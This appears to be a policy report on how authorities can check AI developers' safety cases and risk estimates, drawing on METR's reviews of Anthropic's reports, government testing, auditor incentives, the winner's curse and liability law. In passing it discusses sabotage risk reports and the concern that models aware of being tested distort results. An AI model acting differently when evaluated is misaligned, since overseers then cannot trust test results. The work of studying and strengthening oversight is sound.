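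METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. One interview is weak evidence, especially if the person volunteered. An authority would learn more by choosing interviewees itself from a list of everyone who had worked on the tests.

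METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in early 2026.

| Document | Time from start to final review | METR's main objections | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 69 days | Anthropic was too confident that its models' awareness of being tested had not distorted the results | METR's significant objections fell from six to three, and minor ones from 17 to nine |
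| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 days | Awareness of testing again; little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities | METR dropped two significant and six minor objections after Anthropic revised the report |
| Section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report | 52 days | A small staff survey could not support a finding of "very low" risk | METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey |

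In all three cases, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk but objected to the evidence, especially the staff survey. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that five of the 16 had at first given a different answer, and that Anthropic contacted all five to clarify. Four then said the model fell short, and one never answered the question directly.

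Following up only the alarming answers biases the result in one direction, even if every conversation is honest, because an employee who had wrongly judged the model incapable would not have been called. The survey's options were also too coarse. The lowest was "less than 50%", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%.

METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for some time with no reports that it had automated a key field of research. METR also wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident.

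An award authority has no such reassurance, because it must decide before the public has used the model. If the February report had been an application, the authority would have had METR's doubts but less of the evidence that settled them. It should have asked Anthropic for better evidence before making an award.

METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It did not do so, and METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants to limit the company's control to removing confidential details. A company can also choose not to commission a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic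 Risk Report*.

When the checker and the developer disagree, it matters who makes the final decision. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. Days later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objects that the company could not be confident of this given METR's figure, although that figure was for a different internal model of similar ability. Anthropic made the decision itself, so it did not have to resolve the disagreement before releasing the model.

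The deepest access so far has been on site. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. An outside reader of a safety case has to rely on the developer's claim that such software works.

### Government tests and the time they get

Government testers mostly run their own new tests. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test in classified facilities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree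 to let US government test AI models* notes that all of this testing was voluntary and that CAISI had no permanent legal standing.

Removing the safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, since refusals may otherwise hide its abilities, but it cannot show how well the safeguards work. If a developer relies on filters to keep its risk below the acceptance criterion, the authority also needs to test the model exactly as customers will use it. The authority should confirm that it is testing the version the developer will release. Mowshowitz reports that METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2's underlying model that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution, but testing a weaker one would make the model look safer than it is.

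Britain's AI Security Institute depends just as much on the developers' consent. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received that model. An authority that planned to rely on the institute's results would have had none for Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relays a report that the White House then asked both companies not to share their late September models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request. By November the institute had access again. According to Help Net Security, it tested the model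 behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), places a testing period of up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", so the public release may be later still. The order sets no minimum testing period. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

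Thirty days is enough for a first check of the argument. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case spent four person-months on it, which would have taken about 13 working days if they had all worked full time. Thirty days contains about 21 working days, so about eight would remain for the developer to answer and the reviewers to read the answers. METR's three reviews of Anthropic reports took 21, 52 and 69 days. The first draft of the 21-day review took 14 days to write, so a 14-day limit would have left Anthropic no time to respond.

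The authority can save time by starting its review before the model is finished. A developer knows the hazards, its acceptance criterion and the structure of its argument months before it has final test results. If reviewers settle disputes about these early, they can spend the 30 days on the model itself. Developers can also allow more time for testing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic manager Dianne Penn as saying the company had tested its November models for longer and with new kinds of evaluation.

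### Who should choose and pay the checker

A developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one and replace a strict one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required yearly audits by outside firms at plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, which reported the plant's pollution to the state regulator.

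Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants, and changed four things for that half:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
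3. Independent engineers carried out "back-checks", in which they returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new system, so their false reports came from the incentives and not from a lack of skill.

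The plants with the new audits also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear once the regulator knew how much they polluted.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each participating AI developer hires the external auditor that will assess it, as the Gujarat plants did. The Gujarat result is a strong reason to expect that some of these auditors will be too lenient. A sensible remedy would be to assign auditors and pay them from a central fund. Developers could pay a fixed fee into the fund with each application, so the public would not bear the cost.

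The result applies best to work that someone else can repeat. An auditor might report that a filter blocked 930 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a second team could then send the same requests to the same model and compare the answers. Repeating a test is easier for AI models than for factory emissions, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, while emissions change from day to day.

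Paying auditors for agreeing with a back-check works poorly when the estimate depends on judgement. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the concentration of particles and compare it with a legal limit, but nobody can measure the true chance that a model will enable a billion-dollar cyberattack, and two honest auditors could reach estimates that differ tenfold. Auditors paid to match a second team's estimate would learn to guess what that team was likely to think. The authority would do better to commission two independent reviews of the most important judgements and publish the reasons for any disagreement.

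Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can test a frontier model in depth. If only three are available, a developer has a one in three chance of being assigned the one it prefers, and each auditor knows it will probably be assigned to the same developer again. The experiment also changed four things together, so it cannot show whether random assignment would work without back-checks. If an authority can afford only part of the package, it should probably keep the central payment and the back-checks, neither of which requires many auditors.

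The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI, because it depended on a regulator that could punish plants. An honest audit of an AI model would have less effect where no authority can block its release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres sponsored by the American government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and restrictions on outside work, and the assessors would take no money from developers. The paper also raises the concern that the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The proposal would help with that, but the Defense Department, which has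 been in a public dispute with Anthropic, would designate the centres. A developer might reasonably want an assessor that is independent of both the department and developers.

External checks matter more because developers have few internal ones. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and seven got zero for the role of internal audit.

### Checking a sample

No authority will have enough reviewers to check everything. Suppose an authority receives 30 applications a year and has five reviewers, who can do 60 person-months of work. If a full review takes four person-months, reviewing all 30 applications would take 120 person-months.

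The authority could start by having one reviewer spend a week on each application, which would use about seven person-months. The DeepMind review suggests that a first reading by experienced people finds many of the problems, so the authority could return the worst files then. The remaining 53 person-months are enough for 13 full reviews. The authority might always review the five systems that could do the most harm and draw the other eight at random from the remaining 25, giving each of the 25 a 32% chance of a full review. It should make the draw only after the developers have submitted their files, so that each has to prepare for a full review.

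Because the files are drawn at random, the authority can also estimate how many of the files it did not review contain serious errors. If two of the eight do, a similar share of the other 17 probably do too. With only eight files reviewed, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%, but an authority that reviewed only suspicious-looking files could not make even this rough estimate.

Random checks within an application are likely to find a widespread problem but likely to miss an isolated one. Suppose an application contains 200 test results and the checker repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If ten of the 200 are false, the checker has a 66% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 10%, even though the whole safety case may depend on that result.

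The checker should therefore examine every result that could change the decision and a random sample of the rest. In the earlier worked example, the checker would start with the largest source of uncertainty, the chance that a successful attack would cost more than $1 billion, rather than with the capability evaluations.

The authority should check its auditors in the same way, by repeating a random sample of each one's tests. It could also occasionally plant a fault in a model it gives them, to see whether they find it. And it should make developers keep the test logs and an exact copy of every model they release, so that it can later investigate any application it did not fully review.

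## Why winning estimates tend to be too low, and how to adjust them

Suppose a buyer checks five bids thoroughly and finds no mistake in any of them. The winning bid's risk estimate is probably still too low, because the buyer chose it partly for being low. This effect is one of four sources of overstatement:

- *Honest optimism*: the developer believes that its system is safer than it is.
- *Favourable tests*: the developer runs or reports the tests that make its system look safest.
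- *Deliberate misstatement*: the developer says something that it knows to be false or misleading.
- *Selection by the award*: the authority picks estimates that happen to err on the low side.

The remedies differ. Punishing false statements, for instance, does nothing about selection, which happens even when every bidder is honest and competent.

### How an award selects errors

In a hypothetical tender, five companies bid to supply the system that passes on urgent patient messages. Each system misses one emergency in 1,000, but nobody knows this. Each company makes an honest estimate of this rate that is as likely to be too high as too low. The errors have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. The buyer chooses the company with the lowest estimate.

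If *σ* is the standard deviation in powers of ten, and the lowest of the bids lies on average *e* standard deviations below the truth, the winning estimate is too low by a factor of

10^(*σ* × *e*).

With five bidders, *e* is 1.163, which gives a factor of 3.8. The average is of logarithms, so a few huge errors don't dominate it.

| Bidders | Typical winning claim | Times too low | Chance that the claim is over ten times too low |
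|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,900 | 1.9 | 4% |
| 5 | 1 in 3,800 | 3.8 | 11% |
| 10 | 1 in 5,900 | 5.9 | 21% |

Economists know this as the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and pays too much.

Licences have the same problem, although applicants do not compete for them. If the acceptance criterion were one missed emergency in 2,000, all of these systems should fail, but about 27% of applicants would pass by luck, with estimates typically four times too low. If the authority tightened the criterion to 1 in 5,000, only 8% would pass, but their estimates would typically be eight times too low. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that raising the bar for public projects makes the estimates of those that pass more misleading.

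They also prove that selecting on rough estimates beats selecting at random, and that the gain grows as the criterion gets stricter. Suppose the true risks of the five systems vary as much as the errors in their estimates. The winner will then typically appear 6.6 times safer than the average system but actually be 2.6 times safer. A strict criterion is therefore still worth having, but the authority should not believe the figures of the applicants that meet it.

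Selecting the lowest estimate can even reward a bidder for putting less work into its own. In the earlier example of five equally safe systems, suppose four of the companies pay for better studies, which cut the standard deviation of their errors to a tenth of a power of ten, and the fifth does not. The fifth then wins about 42% of the time instead of 20%, because its less accurate estimate is more often the lowest. Its estimate is also more often the highest, but a bidder that comes last loses no more than one that comes second.

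### Picking the favourable test

A developer can overstate its model's safety even if every result it reports is true. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test one time in five, while a safe model always passes. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the best result, it can report a pass for a dangerous model 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten tests, this rises to 89%.

If one model in five is dangerous, a pass on a single test leaves a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, but that chance rises to 14% if the developer runs five tests and reports only a pass. Reporting all five results would tell the authority far more, because a dangerous model passes all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. Both effects are smaller in practice, since tests of the same model tend to be wrong together, but hiding four of the five results still withholds most of what the developer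 learned.

The best evidence that AI companies choose which results to publish comes from rankings of quality, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, under rules that let companies publish only the scores they liked. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study.

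On safety, there is better evidence that developers' reporting has gaps than that they select favourable results. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in its *AI Safety Index* that only three of seven leading developers reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other four disliked their results or never ran the tests. The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a clearer but small example of selection, because the company followed up only with employees whose answers were alarming.

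### Lying or luck in public works

Researchers have argued for more than 20 years about why cost estimates for roads and railways are too low. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, a 2002 study by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, found that the estimates governments had used to approve the projects were systematically too low. They concluded that error could not explain this and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation", by which they meant lying. *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects*, a commentary from the think tank Reason Foundation, gives figures from a later paper by Flyvbjerg and Bester. On average, rail projects cost 40% more than estimated and delivered 66% of the forecast benefits, while road projects cost 24% more and delivered 96%.

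Flyvbjerg argues that honest errors should be too high as often as too low. That is true of all proposed projects, but not of those a government picks using the estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how much this matters with the 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects' costs and benefits were each about 15% worse than forecast on average. With 50%, they were about 30% worse. Published studies of real projects find average cost overruns of between zero and 50%, so selection alone could account for much of what Flyvbjerg saw.

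Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence that some promoters lie, but they argue that a record of overruns cannot show it. Similarly, an AI authority that found its winning bidders' estimates too low by a factor of three could not conclude from this that the bidders had lied. It should correct the figures without accusing anyone.

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed Swedish projects from their first plan to completion. Eliasson also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans these projects, so he is not a disinterested judge of it, but the data are unusually complete. For the 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was on average only 4% above the estimate at the go-ahead. Estimates rose much more before the go-ahead, by almost 60% on average between entry into the national plan and readiness to start,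 in a partly overlapping group of projects.

Costs rose by 20% or less on half of those projects, and the most common change was close to zero. Very large increases on a minority of projects pulled up the average. Eliasson infers that planners had reported the most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects can go badly wrong. The imaginary cyberattack estimate has the same gap, with a best guess of 1 in 2,000 and an average of 1 in 750. A developer that reports its best guess may therefore understate the expected harm without being optimistic.

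Eliasson blames the overruns mainly on what he calls lock-in. Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so in practice the government chooses on the early, rough estimate and ignores the later, better one. Lock-in also gives a project's supporters a reason to understate the cost, since nobody will stop the project when the real cost becomes clear. A government that shortlists AI suppliers on rough figures needs to be willing to drop its favourite if better tests go badly, and to tell suppliers this beforehand.

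### The Nimrod Review

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was not chosen over a rival, so selection cannot explain what went wrong with it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found both optimism and misleading statements in the safety case.

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. In the Nimrod Review's view, the widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, fatally undermined the safety case. If the people involved were already sure it was safe, they had little reason to look hard at the hazards.

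The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards open and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was both open and unclassified, according to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the ministry's project team and the defence company QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly. Haddon-Cave recalls that the customer signed off the work during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. A count of the open hazards would have shown that the task was unfinished.

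The review listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. One was that they were "self-fulfilling prophesies", whose writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Another was that auditors checked whether a company had followed the process and paid less attention to the substance. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also agreed with two safety researchers at York that the writers should argue that the risks are controlled, and say where they are not.

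### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is more fundamental than bad practice. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she points to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. She argues that people who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is. They will always find some, she says, because people can argue that any system is safe, even a dangerous one. She concludes that authorities should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

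She wants engineers to search for ways a system could cause a loss. In one assessment of an American missile defence system, a team with no stake in the project used her method to look for ways it could launch a missile by accident. The team found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component worked as intended. This is her own account of her method, but a team writing a case for safety would have had little wish to find these scenarios.

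*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replied in December 2011 to a paper in which Leveson criticised safety cases. Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias was important, and said that this was why the British and Australian offshore regimes relied on a strong regulator to challenge each case. He disputed Leveson's statement that offshore oil, which uses safety cases, had much higher accident rates, writing that she had given no source and that North Sea data did not support it. In support of safety cases, he quoted a 2003 review by the Vectra Group, which found that writing one was sometimes the first time a company had thought about its operations in such a structured way.

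Wilkinson had helped to build both regimes, and his defence depends on the regulator having the staff and standing to reject a case. Most AI developers don't answer to a regulator like that before release, so Leveson's criticism applies more strongly to them than to North Sea oil.

Other defenders would change how developers write the case. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that current practice often suffers from confirmation bias, and proposes that developers stop after adding each layer of the argument, list reasons why it might be wrong, now or later, and deal with them before adding the next layer. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, which the developer treats as a proposal to test. The next layer is the claim that the pump adequately controls the risks of low blood sugar, high blood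 sugar and infection, and the developer has to challenge that layer before going into detail on any of the three.

The method seems sensible, but an illustration cannot show that it reduces bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. A developer that stands to gain $100 million from a release will probably accept weak answers to its own objections.

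### Making somebody argue the other side

An authority can require a counter-argument, which is the best available case that the system is unsafe. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wrote three. For the imaginary model that supposedly cannot enable a billion-dollar cyberattack, the counter-argument might be that the 20 test networks were harder to break into than most real companies, that the testers gave the model worse tools than criminals will have by the spring, and that an attacker could do a billion dollars of damage through one faulty software update, without moving through a large network. The developer would have to answer each point with evidence.

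Whoever writes the critique of a winning estimate needs a reason to do it well. An employee of the developer has the knowledge but may not want to block the release. An outside team paid by the authority has no such conflict, though it needs access and time. In a competition for a contract, the losing bidders have both the expertise and the motive to find fault with the winner. The buyer could show them the winner's argument, with commercial secrets removed, and give them two weeks to object. They would exaggerate, so the buyer should count only objections it can check.

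### Replacing the bidder's figure

The US government has a procedure for adjusting cost estimates that bidders have reason to set too low. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays whatever the work turns out to cost, within limits, so a low estimate helps a company win and loses it little money afterwards. The text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation from before the rewrite that began in 2025 therefore requires a *cost-realism analysis* for these contracts. Officials review the elements of each bidder's estimate and raise or lower any that are unrealistic to arrive at a *probable cost*. They then compare the bids on probable cost instead of the bidders' own totals.

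For example, company A bids $8 million to do a job with ten engineers, and company B bids $10 million. If officials judge that A's approach needs 14 engineers, they raise A's bid to $11.2 million for the comparison, which makes B cheaper.

The same text forbids officials to adjust the offered price on a fixed-price contract, where the company pays for its own overruns. AI risk is much closer to the first kind of contract, because most of the loss from a low estimate falls on other people. A buyer could therefore calculate a *probable risk* for each bid. Suppose a bidder claims that its system misses one emergency in 4,000, but tested it only on messages in English. A quarter of the clinic's patients write in other languages, and similar systems miss one in 500 of their emergencies. The probable rate is then about 1 in 1,450. A rival that tested every language and reported 1 in 2,500 would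 now beat this bid, although it would have lost on the claimed figures.

If bidders know in advance that the buyer will fill gaps with pessimistic figures, they have a reason to do the missing tests themselves. The buyer also needs skilled staff to set those figures. Officials who cannot judge how many engineers a job needs will do a poor cost-realism analysis, and few agencies have people who can judge how much a missing test should raise the risk estimate.

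### Uplifts from past errors

Officials who cannot correct each part of an estimate can add an *uplift* to the total, a standard addition based on how wrong similar estimates have been. Flyvbjerg recommends this method, called reference class forecasting. The planner finds a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each overran, and adds enough to make an overrun acceptably unlikely. Guidance written for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004 advised adding 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to cut the chance of an overrun to one in five.

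Eliasson cites one study that found the British uplifts reduced overruns, and others that found outside checks of early estimates reduced them sharply in Norway. The British result is less impressive than it sounds, because raising the budget reduces overruns even if the railway costs the same.

Multiplying every developer's risk estimate by the same factor can change who gets a licence but not who wins a contract. If past estimates were typically three times too low, a claimed risk of 1 in 2,000 becomes 1 in 667 and fails a criterion of 1 in 1,000. But tripling every bidder's estimate leaves the bidders in the same order. Developers can also anticipate the adjustment and divide their estimates by three. An adjustment based on each company's own record would be harder to avoid, since a company that understated its risk this year would face a larger adjustment next year.

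Uplifts can improve the choice of winner if they depend on how good the evidence is. Suppose comparable systems miss one emergency in 1,000 on average, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation *τ* of half a power of ten. If the error in a bidder's estimate has a standard deviation *σ*, the buyer should believe only a fraction of the claimed improvement on the average, measured in logarithms:

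*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

Bidder A claims a risk of 1 in 4,000, based on a rough study with a *σ* of 0.5. The buyer believes half of the improvement and adjusts the claim to 1 in 2,000. Bidder B claims a risk of 1 in 3,000, based on a thorough study with a *σ* of 0.1. The buyer believes 96% of the improvement and adjusts the claim to about 1 in 2,900, so B wins.

This rule removes the careless bidder's advantage and makes a better study worth paying for. If its inputs are right, it also corrects for selection, however many companies bid. The buyer must judge *σ* from the design of the study, because every bidder would otherwise describe its own study as thorough.

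A buyer that lacks the figures for this rule can test the winner again on new data and use only the new result. In the example with five equally safe systems, the winner claimed 1 in 3,800, but an equally rough second estimate would be as likely to fall above the true 1 in 1,000 as below it. Averaging the two results would keep half of the selection error.

### Tests registered in advance

Medicine guards against researchers picking favourable tests by making them register a trial before they run it. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare in advance which outcome they would measure. Some of the fall may have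 other causes, such as better standard care, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. Still, these numbers make it hard to trust a developer that chooses its main result after seeing all its results.

An AI developer could register a short plan with the authority before testing. The plan would specify the model version, tasks, tools, number of attempts, pass mark and stopping rule. The developer would have to report the result of every registered test. It could run other tests too, and the authority should welcome them, but would give little weight to their good results and full weight to their bad ones.

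A developer can undermine this scheme by running tests in private before registering them. A drug company cannot easily run a secret trial on 5,000 patients, but a developer can try 50 tests over a weekend and register the five that its model passed. The authority can prevent this by withholding the test questions until the developer has registered its plan, or by drawing the final tests at random from a larger set.

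### The missing record

Most of these corrections need a record of past estimates and what happened afterwards. Railway planners have hundreds of finished projects to draw on, but no AI authority appears to have a similar record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that discussions of AI harm mostly infer its severity rather than observe it. Bengio and colleagues report that companies build and release models too quickly for anyone to collect systematic data on how well safeguards work in practice.

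A record of estimates and outcomes would take too long to build for catastrophes. Suppose 100 models are in use, and each developer claims a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a billion-dollar attack. If the claims are 3.8 times too low, the authority should expect about 1.9 such attacks in ten years, rather than the 0.5 that the claims imply, but it would still have a 15% chance of seeing none. By then, the models would have changed so much that the old errors might be of little use for adjusting new estimates.

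Estimates of common failures can be checked much sooner. If a health service handles 50,000 emergency messages a year and the developer estimated that its system would miss one in 3,800, the system should miss about 13. If the true rate is one in 1,000, it will miss about 50, and the authority will know the estimate was wrong well before the year ends. An authority could start by recording estimates of this kind, such as how often attackers will get past a filter, how far a model's scores will rise in the six months after release, and how many serious faults users will report.

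The authority should also record why each estimate changed. Eliasson found that Swedish project files often noted what planners had added to a road or railway but rarely how much each addition cost, so nobody could learn which parts of the estimates had been wrong. The authority should keep the estimates of unsuccessful bidders too, because their systems may go into use elsewhere and the estimates could then be checked. If the losers' estimates turn out to be accurate on average while the winners' are too low, much of the authority's problem is selection.

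## Making developers bear the cost of a wrong or false estimate

In the worked example, a developer that bears none of the harm makes $89 million on average with the weak test and $75 million with the full investigation, a difference of $14 million. One time in ten, the weak test leads the authority to approve a dangerous model. If the authority charged the developer $140 million whenever an approved model proved dangerous, using the weak test would cost the developer an average of $14 million in charges, making the two choices equally profitable. Any larger charge would make the full investigation the better choice for the developer.

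A charge of $140 million is much less than the $1 billion of harm, but it must be larger if the developer might escape it or pay it late. If investigators would trace only one disaster in four to the model, the charge must be $560 million. If instead the developer would always pay, but five years later, and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the charge must be about $225 million.

The authority must also decide what triggers the payment. The $140 million charge depends on what the model does, so a developer cannot avoid it by staying ignorant, and looking for problems makes the developer less likely to have to pay. A fine for lying applies only to false statements, so a developer that runs the weak test and reports the result honestly avoids the fine and keeps its $89 million. Such fines can therefore reduce overstatement, but they do little by themselves about underinvestment.

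### Certified facts in American contracts

American law already makes some government contractors pay for false cost estimates. When the government expects only one bid for a large contract, competition cannot keep the price down, so the bidder must hand over its cost data before the award and certify that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, they are accurate, complete and current. The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, covers all facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the price significantly. It excludes judgments but includes the facts behind them.

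An AI authority could use the same distinction between facts and judgments. A developer's estimate that its model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of enabling a billion-dollar cyberattack is a judgment that nobody could certify as accurate, but the test results behind it are facts. A developer that tested its model on 25 networks and reported only the 20 on which the model failed would have submitted incomplete data, whether it hid the other five results or forgot them. Requiring "current" data would also oblige the developer to hand over a bad result that arrived the day before the award.

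If a contractor's defective data raised the price of a contract, the government cuts the price by the same amount. The contractor repays any overpayment with interest and, if it knew the data were defective, pays the same amount again. If the overpayment was $5 million, the contractor pays, before interest, $5 million for an honest mistake and $10 million for a knowing overstatement. Knowing overstatement is therefore profitable on average if the government catches fewer than half of cases, and carelessness is profitable unless it catches every case. The False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its loss from fraud, lowers the break-even detection rate for knowing overstatement to one in three.

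The law's rejection of certain excuses would be especially useful for AI. According to the text on govinfo, a contractor cannot argue that it was the only supplier and would have got the same price anyway, or that officials should have noticed the fault. It can argue that the government did not rely on the data. Without the rule on sole suppliers, a developer of the only model good enough for a task would have an easy defence, since the buyer would probably have bought the model whatever the tests showed.

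To work for risk, the certification system would need to cover competitive bids as well. It applies to purchases without competition, which makes sense for prices because rivals push them down. But competition tends to make risk estimates less reliable, since the buyer may pick the bidder who underestimates risk the most.

The larger difficulty is that the law only requires a contractor to disclose facts it already has. A missile manufacturer learns what its parts cost when it buys them, but an AI developer can sell a model without finding out how often its filters fail. Requiring developers to certify every test result would give them another reason to avoid tests that might go badly, so the authority would also have to list compulsory tests.

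Congress has recently narrowed the cost rules. Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) reports that the threshold for certified data rose from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts entered into after 30 June 2026. Another provision exempts "non-traditional" defence contractors, those that have not worked in the past year on a contract covered by the government's cost accounting standards. In Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), the lawyer Dan Ramish cites an estimate that all but 7.5% of the defence industrial base could qualify. Many AI developers probably could, and the law also exempts products on commercial sale. The existing rules would therefore seldom apply to a frontier model, even if Congress added safety data to them.

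### Prison for false safety information

Section 24 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers companies seeking permission to operate self-driving vehicles as well as those that already operate them. A company commits an offence if it gives the government information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to safety. Information matters to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. A company also commits an offence if it withholds safety information that the government has required, or destroys it to keep it from the government.

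The prosecution does not have to prove that the company knew the information was false. The company must instead prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. An applicant that says its cars reliably detect people lying in the road, but has never tested this at night, will struggle to show that it was diligent, even if it believed the claim. California's law on frontier models, by contrast, excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

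The offence still does not require applicants to investigate. An applicant that writes "we have not tested this at night" has told the truth. The government would have to ask for the night tests, and failing to supply the results would then be an offence.

The maximum sentence for the offence under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is five years in prison, or 14 years if somebody dies or is seriously injured in a kind of incident that the missing information would have shown to be more likely. Companies cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. Each company nominates a person responsible for its information. If the company commits the offence, that person does too, unless they prove that they were diligent themselves. The company's own diligence does not protect them. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

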